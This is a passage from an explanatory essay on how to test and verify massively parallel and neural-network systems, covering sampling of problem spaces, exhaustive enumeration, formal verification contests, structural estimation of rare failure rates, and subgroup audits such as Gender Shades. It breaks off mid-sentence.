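# Debugging and evaluating massively parallel cognitive architectures: sampling the problem space and verifying adequate performance

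## What these systems are and why they are hard to check

A massively parallel cognitive architecture is a system meant to perform a range of mental tasks, such as reading, remembering or diagnosing an illness, using very many simple units that work at the same time. Many of these systems are connectionist, which means that their units loosely resemble neurons and they store knowledge in the strengths of the connections between units. Hardware for running them at scale arrived in the 1980s, and the large language models of 2026 belong to the same family. Nobody can tell from the structure of such a system which problems it will get right. People have to test it by giving it problems and checking the answers, and they have time to try only a tiny fraction of the problems it may be given.

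### Three systems

Thinking Machines Corporation brought the Connection Machine to market in April 1986. Tucker and Robertson's 1988 paper, *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*, describes a full machine as having 65,536 processors. Each processor worked on one bit at a time and had its own memory, 4,096 bits in the first model and 65,536 in the second. A processor took about 24 microseconds to add two 32-bit numbers, but all the processors could add at once, so a full machine could do some two billion additions a second.

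The machine's programs were hard to check when their behaviour depended more on examples than on instructions. The parallel hardware was not the cause, because a front-end computer sent out a single stream of instructions and every processor applied the same instruction to its own piece of data, so a programmer could follow the program from top to bottom as on any other computer. David Waltz, a computer scientist at Thinking Machines and Brandeis University, described one kind of example-based program in an essay for Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988). He and Craig Stanfill called it memory-based reasoning. In a medical version, each processor holds one past patient's symptoms and diagnosis. The machine broadcasts a new patient's symptoms to all the processors, each computes how closely its record matches, and the program proposes the diagnosis from the closest matches.

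The accuracy of such a program was usually reported as a percentage. *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence and Grand Challenge AI Applications* (Kitano, 1993) reported that a memory-based program called PACE assigned the right occupation code to 57% of census returns and the right industry code to 83%. For an expert system called AICOS, the figures were 37% and 57%. PACE was clearly more accurate, but these percentages don't show which occupations made up the 43% it got wrong.

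Two decades later, *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) presented Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million neurons. Spaun takes 28-by-28-pixel images as input and draws its answers with a simulated arm. The same model, unchanged between tasks, copies handwritten digits, recognises them, learns which of three choices brings the most reward, repeats lists, counts, answers questions about a list, completes patterns from examples and solves problems modelled on an intelligence test. It correctly recognised 94% of handwritten digits it had not been trained on, compared with about 98% for people.

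Spaun is easier to interpret than most networks. Its designers defined concepts as patterns of neural activity, so they can compare a group of neurons' firing with those patterns and see, for example, that the memory holds a two in third place. This shows what the memory contains at one moment for one input, but not which digits Spaun will misread. The team found the error rate by showing it digits. Each build of Spaun also differs, because the program draws the neurons' properties at random. For the list-repeating task, the team ran 40 instances and compared the whole group with human data.

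A large language model is a network with billions of connection strengths, or hundreds of billions or more in bigger models. Its makers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It uses the same connections to translate, do arithmetic, write programs and answer questions about medicine. Unlike Spaun's designers, its makers do not start by assigning a pattern to each concept in a vocabulary.

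### Where the knowledge is

The obvious way to store knowledge in a network is to give each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. They contrast it with a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items.

Their example concerns apes and onions. A toy version, with invented numbers, has six units. Three are on for every ape, one is on only for chimpanzees, one only for gibbons and one only for gorillas. All six connect to an output that stands for "likes onions". Every connection starts at zero, and the output is the sum of the connections from whichever units are on. To teach the network that chimpanzees like onions (an output of 1), a trainer raises each of the four active connections by 0.25. The output for gorillas is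 now 0.75, though nobody has taught the network anything about gorillas, because they share three of those four units. The trainer next teaches the network that gibbons do not like onions (an output of 0), spreading the change evenly over the active connections. The output for gibbons drops to 0, but the output for chimpanzees also drops, to 0.44. The trainer has to alternate between the two lessons many times before the network gets both right.

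| Output for | After the lesson on chimpanzees | After one lesson on gibbons | After repeating both lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gibbons | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gorillas | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

At the end, the three shared connections are at 0.14 each, the chimpanzee connection is at 0.57 and the gibbon connection is at −0.43. With six connections, a patient reader can still work out what the network will return for any ape. In a network that holds thousands of facts in the same connections, each strength is the sum of adjustments made for thousands of different reasons. Hinton and colleagues write that one cannot point to the place where a particular item is stored.

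The method is attractive because it makes guesses like the one about gorillas. People generalise in much the same way, and a local scheme needs extra machinery to do it. This guessing also makes the method hard to check, since the same calculations produce both sound guesses and bad ones. Hinton and colleagues go further and deny any sharp line between a real memory and a plausible reconstruction, because both are stable patterns of activity and nothing in the pattern distinguishes them.

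Rules look easier to repair. In his Daedalus essay, Waltz gives the rule that if something is a bird, it can fly. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it fails for penguins and fix it by adding a condition that excludes flightless birds. The other rules stay the same, whereas teaching the network about gibbons disturbed what it had learned about chimpanzees.

But Waltz cited the rule to attack it. A bird also cannot fly if it is dead, has its feet in cement, or has been trained with electric shocks to stay on the ground, and he saw no way to complete the list. He added that nobody knew how to check a set of rules for completeness and consistency. Rules therefore have a limited advantage, since a reader can find and fix a bad one but cannot certify the whole set.

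### Waltz's statement of the problem

A year earlier, in 1987, Waltz briefly discussed debugging in *Connectionist Models*. He wrote that systems with distributed knowledge cannot explain what they know, and that except in very simple cases a person cannot tell from their structure whether they are complete and robust. The only way to test them is to give them examples and judge their performance. He thought this problem was especially serious for fault-tolerant systems, which may work well most of the time with one seriously defective module but do much worse than they should in marginal cases. Debugging a system whose modules mask each other's errors seemed to him "quite intractable".

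Sound modules can hide a defect in another module. Waltz had in mind language systems in which separate modules for syntax, meaning and topic all influence the choice of a word's sense. Suppose the meaning module is defective and always favours the riverside sense of "bank". On a newspaper's financial pages, the topic module favours the money sense strongly enough to outweigh it, so a thousand test stories from those pages reveal nothing wrong. Then comes a story about an angler who stops at the bank to cash a cheque. The topic module is nearly undecided because the story involves both fishing and a cheque, so the defective module causes the system to choose the wrong sense. The failure appears only where the sound modules are weak, and an engineer who investigates may well conclude that the topic module is at fault because it was nearly undecided. Researchers have since measured this kind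 of compensation inside trained networks, and people who study brain damage have long had to allow for it.

Waltz offered no experimental evidence, and the networks of the day could hardly have supplied any. By his own account, they had learned small numbers of items or were toys built by hand for a single task. The passage carries weight because Waltz advocated these systems, worked for a company that sold the hardware, and recommended fault tolerance as one of their features in the same paper. He also recommended them because they degrade gracefully, whereas a rule-based system fails completely as soon as a situation falls slightly outside its rules. But graceful degradation is harder for a tester to notice than complete failure, because the system keeps producing answers that look reasonable.

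Waltz thought it very unlikely that a single large, randomly wired module could learn everything, and he expected designers to lay out many modules and specify what passed between them. Large language models have gone against that expectation. Their layout is designed, but it consists of similar layers stacked on one another, the connection strengths start out random, and nobody assigns one layer to grammar and another to arithmetic. This makes the problem of checking them worse, because an engineer working on Waltz's kind of system could at least have tested the modules one at a time.

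Evolving a program instead of writing it can lead to the same difficulty. W. Daniel Hillis, who conceived the Connection Machine, described in the same issue of Daedalus how he had evolved programs for sorting numbers. Each individual in his simulation carried a pattern of comparisons and exchanges, and its chance of survival depended on how accurately and efficiently that pattern sorted. The survivors produced offspring by combining their patterns, with an occasional random mutation. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands yielded very efficient sorting programs. Hillis had written the simulation himself, yet he did not understand in detail how the programs worked. If the simulation had produced no working programs, he would have had "very little idea about how to fix it". The makers of a trained network are in a similar position. When it does badly,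 they can change the data or the training and try again, but they have no line of code to correct.

Sorting is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a list is in order. Hillis expected the same lack of understanding if a similar process ever produced a system with emergent intelligence. That system's answers would be much harder to check. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued at about the same time that nobody could fully debug a program on the scale of a human mind, however its makers had written it. In 2007, nearly twenty years later, Anderson, Allopenna and colleagues suspected in *Programming a Parallel Computer* that the hardest part of a brain-like computer would be using it, and they were still asking what it would do well and what it would do poorly.

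### Terms

In testing, the *problem space* of a system is the set of all problems or inputs that it may receive. For a chess program, this is the set of positions from which somebody may ask it to play. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used the phrase differently in *Human Problem Solving* (1972), to mean the states that a solver searches while working on one problem. In chess, these states form the tree of positions that can follow from the one on the board. Kitano puts the search space of chess at about 10^120.

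A *region* is a part of the problem space whose members share features likely to affect performance. For a program that codes census returns, the returns of people who hold two jobs might form one region, and returns written in trade slang another. A region begins as a guess about which features matter. The *operational profile* is how often each kind of problem occurs in actual use. The same census program would have different operational profiles in a fishing port and a university town, so it could fail twice as often in one as in the other.

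A *failure* is a wrong output or act, and a *fault* is the defect that causes it. One fault may cause thousands of failures, or none for years if the inputs that trigger it never arrive or other parts compensate. In a rule-based program the fault is usually an identifiable rule, and in a memory-based one it may be an old record with the wrong code. The definition of a fault is harder to apply to networks. After the single lesson on gibbons, the onion network returned 0.44 for chimpanzees instead of 1, even though every connection was exactly as the training procedure had set it.

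The *scorer* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A few lines of code could score Hillis's sorting programs, but the scorer for a diagnosis may be a physician, who is sometimes wrong too.

### How large the problem space is

Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, and consider only prompts of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of one sentence. There are 50,000 choices for each position, so the number of prompts is

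50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 10^94.

A tester running a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 2 × 10^67 of them by now. Spaun also has too many possible inputs to test them all. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or roughly 10^236.

Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish and nearly all of those images are noise, so a fairer count would include only what a person might plausibly write. If just ten of the 50,000 tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10^20 prompts. Testing them at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years, and each further token would multiply the time by ten. Real prompts can be many thousands of tokens long. Language models also usually choose their words partly by chance, so a model that answers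 a prompt correctly once may answer it wrongly the next time.

Testing is possible only because problems resemble one another. The onion network generalised from chimpanzees to gorillas, and this kind of generalisation gives a tester some reason to expect that a system which handles one problem will handle similar ones. The tester has to find out how far that expectation holds and where it fails.

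### Finding regions, sampling them and confirming performance

Hillis's Daedalus essay illustrates sampling with the problem of estimating how many words a person knows. The method is to pick words at random from a dictionary, find the fraction the person knows, and multiply that fraction by the number of words in the dictionary. Each of these three steps can go wrong by itself.

Choosing the dictionary corresponds to finding the regions. Slang and trade terms that the dictionary leaves out never come up in the test, which is why Hillis thought such tests gave only a lower bound on what a person knows. The same gap is more dangerous when testing a machine, because a region missing from the tester's list may be full of failures, and omitting it would make the system look better than it is.

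Sampling the words means deciding how many to take and whether to take them evenly or according to how often people use them. Confirming performance means deciding what counts as knowing a word, and then whether the person knows enough words for a given purpose, such as reading a newspaper or translating a contract.

Care over one task does not make up for neglect of another. If region *i* makes up a share *p_i* of actual use and the system fails on a fraction *f_i* of the problems in it, the overall failure rate is the sum of *p_i* × *f_i* over all regions. Suppose a system fails on one problem in a thousand across 99% of its use, and on half the problems in the remaining 1%. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%, and about five in six of its failures come from that 1%. A tester who draws 100 problems at random from actual use has a 37% chance of drawing none from the bad region. A much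 larger sample would put the overall rate close to 0.6%, which many buyers would accept, but nobody would see that most of the failures came from one region unless they sorted the failures by kind.

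## When proof, enumeration or inspection can replace testing by example

Sampling can miss a small region full of failures, so it makes sense to check first whether sampling is necessary. If the system is small enough, a tester can try every case.

### Trying every case

Baxter (2025), in *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, which first appeared in 1992, used a Connection Machine both to sample and to try every case. He was looking for networks that could learn using only local information, so that each connection changed only in response to the two units it joined. The networks had to be able to learn any of the four rules that turn one binary input into one binary output: copy the input, reverse it, always answer yes, or always answer no. Baxter evolved the networks much as Hillis had evolved his sorting programs, with 8,192 networks in each generation,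 one per processor.

At first Baxter taught every network under the same conditions, and the winners could not learn under any others. He then varied the order of the four rules, the order of the examples within each rule, and the number of times a network updated itself after each example. He tried using between two and six random combinations of these conditions in each generation and settled on five, the smallest number that consistently produced general learners.

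Baxter could test every combination because there were only 480. The four rules can come in 24 orders, the two examples in two orders during teaching and two during testing, and the number of updates can take five values. He tested the best network of each generation on all 480 combinations from 16 random starting states, which made 7,680 tests per network. In the run he plotted, the score on the full set stayed low for several generations after the best score on the five sampled combinations had reached the maximum. Four of his five runs produced a network with a perfect score on the full set, the quickest in 35 generations, and he gave up on the fifth after 200.

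Selection probably explains part of this gap. Suppose every network in the population could learn just under 30% of the combinations. Each would have a 0.24% chance of passing five random ones, so on average about 20 of the 8,192 would get a perfect score by luck. The same thing can happen when a laboratory tries many versions of a model on one small test and keeps the one with the highest score.

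Even the 7,680 tests were incomplete, because Baxter had drawn the starting states at random. For one network, he checked every state instead. The network had five units and two adjustable connections, each with two possible values, so it had only 2^7 = 128 possible states. He listed them all and worked out where each one led. With the input held fixed, every state settled into one of eight stable states, four for each input value, and each of the four rules corresponded to a pair of these. From the list, Baxter could also see how teaching moved the network from one pair to another, and that it would learn any of the rules given enough updates. He found no part of the network that did a recognisable part of the job, and the adjustable connections did not simply store the answers. Enumeration still worked, because it only requires listing the cases and scoring them.

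Few systems are this small. Each extra binary input doubles the number of cases. At a million cases a second, checking every setting of 32 binary inputs takes 72 minutes, but checking every setting of 64 inputs would take 585 years even at a billion cases a second. The tester also needs an automatic scorer, because nobody can judge four billion answers by hand. If the system's answers vary by chance, each case needs many runs.

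Some problem spaces can be tested exhaustively even though they look too large. If a circuit has 100 binary inputs but only 20 of them affect its output, about a million tests cover every case. But the tester first has to prove that the other 80 make no difference, because no feasible number of tests could establish that for certain.

### Proving a property

Formal verification of a network starts with a property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition the output must meet for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

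A hypothetical network estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane. Its input *x* runs from −1 (a metre to the left) to 1 (a metre to the right). Its two hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. One unit receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. The property to verify is that the output is at most 1.5 metres for every *x* in this range.

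The verifier first calculates bounds for each layer. Each unit receives a number between −1 and 1, so it passes on a number between 0 and 1, and the output must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because the calculation treats the two units separately, as if the car could be a metre to the left and a metre to the right at once.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the second unit passes on 0 and the first passes on at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit passes on 0 and the second passes on at most 1, so the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every possible *x*, so the verifier has proved the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

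Verifiers for larger networks repeat these steps many times. They keep the bounds tight by recording how each unit depends on the inputs, and they avoid splitting on units whose sign the bounds already determine. Many begin with a quick search for a counterexample, because a single one disproves the property. But *k* undecided units can produce up to 2^*k* cases, and if the verifier runs out of time, the tester still doesn't know whether the property holds.

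A verifier is unlikely to be fast on every network, because finding an input that breaks a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but a fast method for finding answers would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that they satisfy every condition in a list, with conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

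Such a list can easily be turned into a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU with input *c* − *a* − *b* outputs 1 when the condition above fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such unit for each condition and adds up the failures, while other units detect any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. The list has a solution only if some input of zeros and ones produces no failures. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on 3-SAT.

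NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but verifiers can handle many networks that people use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 3,618 problems on 553 networks and an average time limit of about two and a half minutes. The table lists some of the networks and properties that verifiers attempted in the contest, though they did not necessarily solve every problem.

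| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice it gives |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
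| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label stays the same under small changes, from one pixel to all of them |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly connection strengths. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could in principle produce 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some properties took seconds, others took days, and some attempts never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each property. The vision transformers belong to the same family as the networks in large language models, but the team that supplied them cut them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than these vision transformers.

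The contest report also includes success rates for six image classifiers trained to withstand small changes. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, which had up to 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier labelled 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the verifier proved that the label would stay correct if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range, and for 6.6% it ran out of time. A wider network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct for only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. Training the narrower design to withstand changes four times as large reduced its accuracy to 57.2% and the proven share to 35.5%.

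Sampling is still needed alongside these proofs, because each proof covers only the immediate surroundings of one photograph. The 66.0% is an estimate, from 10,000 photographs, of how often a proof would succeed on others. The safety certificates for controllers cover much more, because the property has to hold everywhere within the bounds. That is feasible when the state has at most six dimensions and an engineer can write down which states are safe. Nobody can write down a formula for which arrays of pixels show a cat, so people who verify image classifiers instead prove that the answer doesn't change near a photograph that somebody has already labelled.

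Language raises the same difficulty. One set of problems in the contest involves a small classifier that has to recognise when users are asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier receives as a point in a 30-dimensional space. The researchers who supplied these problems generated variations of each question and found the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The verifiers then had to prove that the classifier was right everywhere in the box. But another wording of the question may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

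A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. In the contest, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The team behind α,β-CROWN supplied problems in which some counterexamples are deliberately hard to find, to catch verifiers that report false properties as proven. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. If an output is very close to the limit, a property that was proven may still fail on the computer. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for such cases in 2026 but acknowledge that the problem remains. That year's runner-up was a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Such programs need checking too, and one way the contest tests them is by example, using 3-SAT problems with known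 answers.

### Reading the program

A programmer can sometimes tell that an ordinary program is correct by reading its code. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak argued that nobody could do this for a program that modelled an entire human mind.

He first estimated its size, allowing 100,000 items for words and concepts, 100,000 for general knowledge, 100,000 for goals, and 600,000 for what a person can recognise and do. He then added memories of events. A life of 70 years has about 36 million minutes. If a person learns one new thing every minute, spends a third of the time in dreamless sleep and forgets nine-tenths of the rest, more than two million memories remain, which brings the total to about three million items. Assuming that each item would take at least a page or so to write out, he reckoned that the program would be at least 100 times as big as the software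 for the missile defence system the United States was then planning, which was expected to need up to 10 million lines.

Nobody had a way to check huge programs. Cherniak cited studies that found about one error in every 100 statements, even in properly tested programs. The computer scientist David Parnas had seen complete proofs of correctness only for programs of under 500 lines. A proof for a huge program would be so long that it would be as hard to trust as the program itself.

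Cherniak's most striking calculation concerns a simpler job, which is to check that a set of beliefs contains no contradiction. The truth-table method tries every combination of true and false, so a table for *n* independent beliefs has 2^*n* lines. He imagined a computer that checks one line in the time that light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10^23 lines a second. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check

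2.9 × 10^23 × 6.3 × 10^17 ≈ 1.8 × 10^41 lines.

A truth table for 138 beliefs has 2^138 ≈ 3.5 × 10^41 lines, so the computer would not have finished it yet. Using the current estimate of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe changes the limit by only one belief.

This rules out the truth-table method, but programs called satisfiability solvers can often solve problems with many thousands of variables. Each time a solver reaches a contradiction, it uses it to rule out a whole block of combinations. Some much smaller problems are still too hard for these solvers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 verification contest, applies the same technique to networks.

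Cherniak recognised that size alone doesn't make a system impossible to check. A computer disk has an enormous number of parts, but they are alike and largely independent, so a tester can check a sample of them. Cherniak expected the mind's program, by contrast, to be a patchwork of special-purpose rules in which an error in one belief would spread to others. This was a conjecture, since he had no such program to examine, and he noted that people keep some of their beliefs apart, which limits the spread. Waltz had worried about the opposite problem, that sound modules would hide a faulty one.

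Cherniak's argument about shortcuts holds up better, and it doesn't depend on the program's size. Perfect reasoning often takes too long, so a mind has to use quick methods that are sometimes wrong, and there is no point in trying to prove that a program using them is always correct. The tester has to find out whether it is right often enough on the problems that matter, and somebody has to decide which problems those are. Richard Karp, who studied quick methods for hard mathematical problems, asked how anyone could know what the population of problems would be. Karp and Michael Luby analysed one group of methods mathematically and still ended their paper with the results of running an algorithm on six examples.

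Cherniak concluded that testers would have to identify the regions of interest, find ways to sample them and verify that performance was reasonable. He added that massively parallel connectionist systems could only make this harder, though he didn't explain why. One reason is that working out what a trained network's connection strengths do is computationally hard in many cases.

But a tester can establish some properties without understanding the whole system. Cherniak accepted that small, cleanly separated parts would be easier to manage. An engineer can also put a check around a network that nobody understands. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such check, called a safety shield. The network proposes an action, and a separate program derived from written safety rules checks it and substitutes a safe action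 if the proposed one is unsafe. In another design, the shield gives the network only safe actions to choose from.

A shield could keep a warehouse robot below walking pace even if nobody understood how the network planned its routes. A rule against bumping into people would be harder to enforce, because the shield would need data on where people were, and that data might have to come from another network.

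Renkhoff and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what people want. An engineer can verify that the robot stays below walking pace, but it may still bring the wrong boxes. Cherniak's argument still holds for validation. Nobody can list everything that people want from a system with the range of a human mind, so testers have to use examples for whatever the requirements leave out.

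### Estimating averages from a network's structure

Often a tester only needs to know how often a system fails, not a guarantee that it never will. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out a plan for calculating failure rates from a network's structure instead of counting failures in a sample. ARC eventually aims to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, which might be far too rare to show up in ordinary tests.

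Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold at once, and that each holds in one case in a million. The rate of catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Estimating that rate by counting catastrophes would take roughly 10^18 samples, but a tester who knew about the three conditions could estimate each rate separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them. This saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million.

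ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure, no longer than roughly its list of parameters, that lets a computer estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling would in about the same time. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. If the computer has time for about 1/ε² runs of the network, the squared error of its estimate should be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. The explanation is for the computer to use, and people may find it as hard to read as the network itself.

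To rule out explanations that just state the average, ARC requires one explanation to serve for many different questions about the network, and judges the estimates on questions chosen at random. The method must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and does not assume that untried inputs will behave like tried ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement. ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. It hopes that a method that never did worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

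*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) has since achieved this for one simple class of networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The paper studies MLPs with random connection strengths and assumes inputs drawn at random from a bell curve.

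For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006. In later layers, the inputs follow a bell curve only approximately and depend on one another, so the method keeps a summary of each layer. This includes each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together and, in more elaborate versions, how groups of three or four do. The method calculates each layer's summary from the previous one until it reaches the output.

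Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently demanding accuracy target, this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers units whose response is a polynomial, but the main experiments used ReLUs. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and minor operations take up most of the running time in the team's current programs.

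The method did particularly well on rare events. The team used it to estimate the chance that a number inside a network would exceed a threshold, with as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events rarer than about one in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing zero. The method's estimates had a typical error of under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

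As of 2026, though, nobody can use this method in place of sampling to test a large trained network. Training gives the connection strengths a structure that the method doesn't take into account. In 2025, ARC had only partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training had changed just the connections to the output. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the network learned. They still conjecture that some mechanistic method with access to the network's training history can match any way of estimating. If they are right, somebody could, for instance, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The present method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs,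 and nobody has one for the questions people ask a language model.

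## Describing the problem space and finding the regions that matter

A tester can sort people's questions into kinds even without a mathematical description of them. The choice of kinds matters because a region full of failures can go unnoticed when its results are averaged into those of a larger group.

### What an average can hide

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) audited three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. It tested them on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped the results by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

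The 34.7% came from IBM's program. Its error rates were:

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.7% | 7.1% | 20.3% |
| Men | 12.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Both | 22.4% | 3.2% | 12.1% |

A tester who divided the faces only by gender, or only by skin type, would have noticed a problem but put the worst error rate at 20% or 22%. Finding the worst region requires dividing the faces by both features at once.

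The overall error rate of 12.1% also depends on whose faces are in the test. In IJB-A, a benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. With that mix, and with its error rate in each group unchanged, IBM's program would have had an overall error rate of about 5%.

But every extra feature with two values doubles the number of regions, and soon many of them contain no examples. The tester therefore has to choose which features to use, and may base the choice on a theory of the mind, the demands of each problem, records of use or how serious a failure would be.

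### Regions drawn from theories of the mind

If a system is supposed to do whatever a mind does, a theory of the mind ought to list what to test. Allen Newell drew up such lists in 1980 and 1990, because he thought psychologists had become absorbed in particular experiments and lost sight of the mind as a whole. In 2003 the psychologists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed his lists into 12 criteria, which they called the Newell Test. They used the criteria to grade classical connectionism and their own theory, ACT-R, which combines explicit rules with numerical activation levels that determine how easily it retrieves a memory.

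| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Working at human speed | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with a changing world | Mixed | Better |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
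| Development from childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Fit with the brain | Best | Worse |

Anderson and Lebiere graded each theory only relative to itself. They gave connectionism a "better" on language because it had done better there than on most other criteria, so the grade doesn't show whether it did better than ACT-R. They had first given letter grades to ACT-R alone. When reviewers persuaded them to include connectionism, they decided they shouldn't grade their own theory in competition with a rival.

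A list like this helps identify areas that a field has neglected. Connectionist researchers had built impressive models of reading and driving, but most of the models did only one task, so they fell short on the criterion of flexible behaviour. Connectionist models were also weak on the criterion of vast knowledge, partly because new learning could overwrite old, as when the lesson on gibbons overwrote the lesson on chimpanzees in the onion network.

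But a criterion for a theory still has to be turned into test problems. Anderson and Lebiere could suggest testing language by having a system read a passage and answer questions about it, but they found no satisfactory measure for development or evolution and had to rely on judgement.

A cognitive decathlon comes closer to a usable test. Steven Vere suggested the idea in 1992 as a contest in which systems compete on their total score over many events, so that an all-rounder could beat a specialist. The US defence research agency DARPA later paid for a detailed design as part of a programme on brain-inspired architectures. Mueller's 2008 conference paper, *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, describes roughly 20 tasks in six groups: vision, search and navigation, manual control, knowledge, language, and simple movements. The designers aimed for the abilities of a two-year-old.

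They also graded the tasks within a group by difficulty. In the vision tasks, a system has to say whether two objects are the same. It first compares objects facing the same way, then distinguishes objects that differ only in size, then matches objects that have been rotated, and finally compares moving scenes. A tester can see from the results where in the region the system begins to fail.

Some tasks also compare how a system performs with how people do. In one, a robot must visit every light in a room by a short route. People usually find routes about 5% longer than the shortest possible, and the time they take grows in proportion to the number of stops. A system that found perfect routes but slowed down enormously as lights were added would be competent on small problems, but its results would not resemble a person's. Mueller treats competence and resemblance as separate standards because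 a designer may want either.

Separate events can still miss failures that occur when a system needs several abilities at once. *Development of a Large-Scale Integrated Neurocognitive Architecture* (Reggia, Tagamets and colleagues, 2006) proposed a massively parallel design for the same DARPA programme. It distinguished the tasks a system performs, such as navigating or following speech, from the mechanisms it uses, such as working memory or deduction, and stressed that these have to work together. One weak mechanism could impair several tasks, so a tester might group problems by mechanism as well as by task. The DARPA design included complex "challenge scenarios" to test the abilities together.

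DARPA did not fund the later phases, so nobody found out how well any of this worked on the systems it was meant for. Mueller (2010) partially implemented many of the tasks in PEBL, a program for building psychology experiments.

The design itself had gaps. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy compared it with a widely used model of human intelligence that has ten broad abilities, and recommended at least two dissimilar tests for each ability. They wanted to add tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, reading and writing, arithmetic, processing speed and reaction time.

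They also explained why an ordinary IQ test would be a poor substitute. Two researchers had reported that a program of only 960 lines reached average human scores on several IQ tests by answering arithmetic, logic and pattern questions, though it scored almost nothing on language. In people, a good score on a few kinds of question is decent evidence of wider ability, but a program can get that score without the wider ability. Tests can also miss real abilities. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a dog would get zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read. A list of regions taken from human psychology therefore has to be checked again for each new kind of system.

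### Regions drawn from what a problem demands

Burden offers a more exact way to describe a problem space. A task *M* is a set of instances, and a list of parameters picks out each one:

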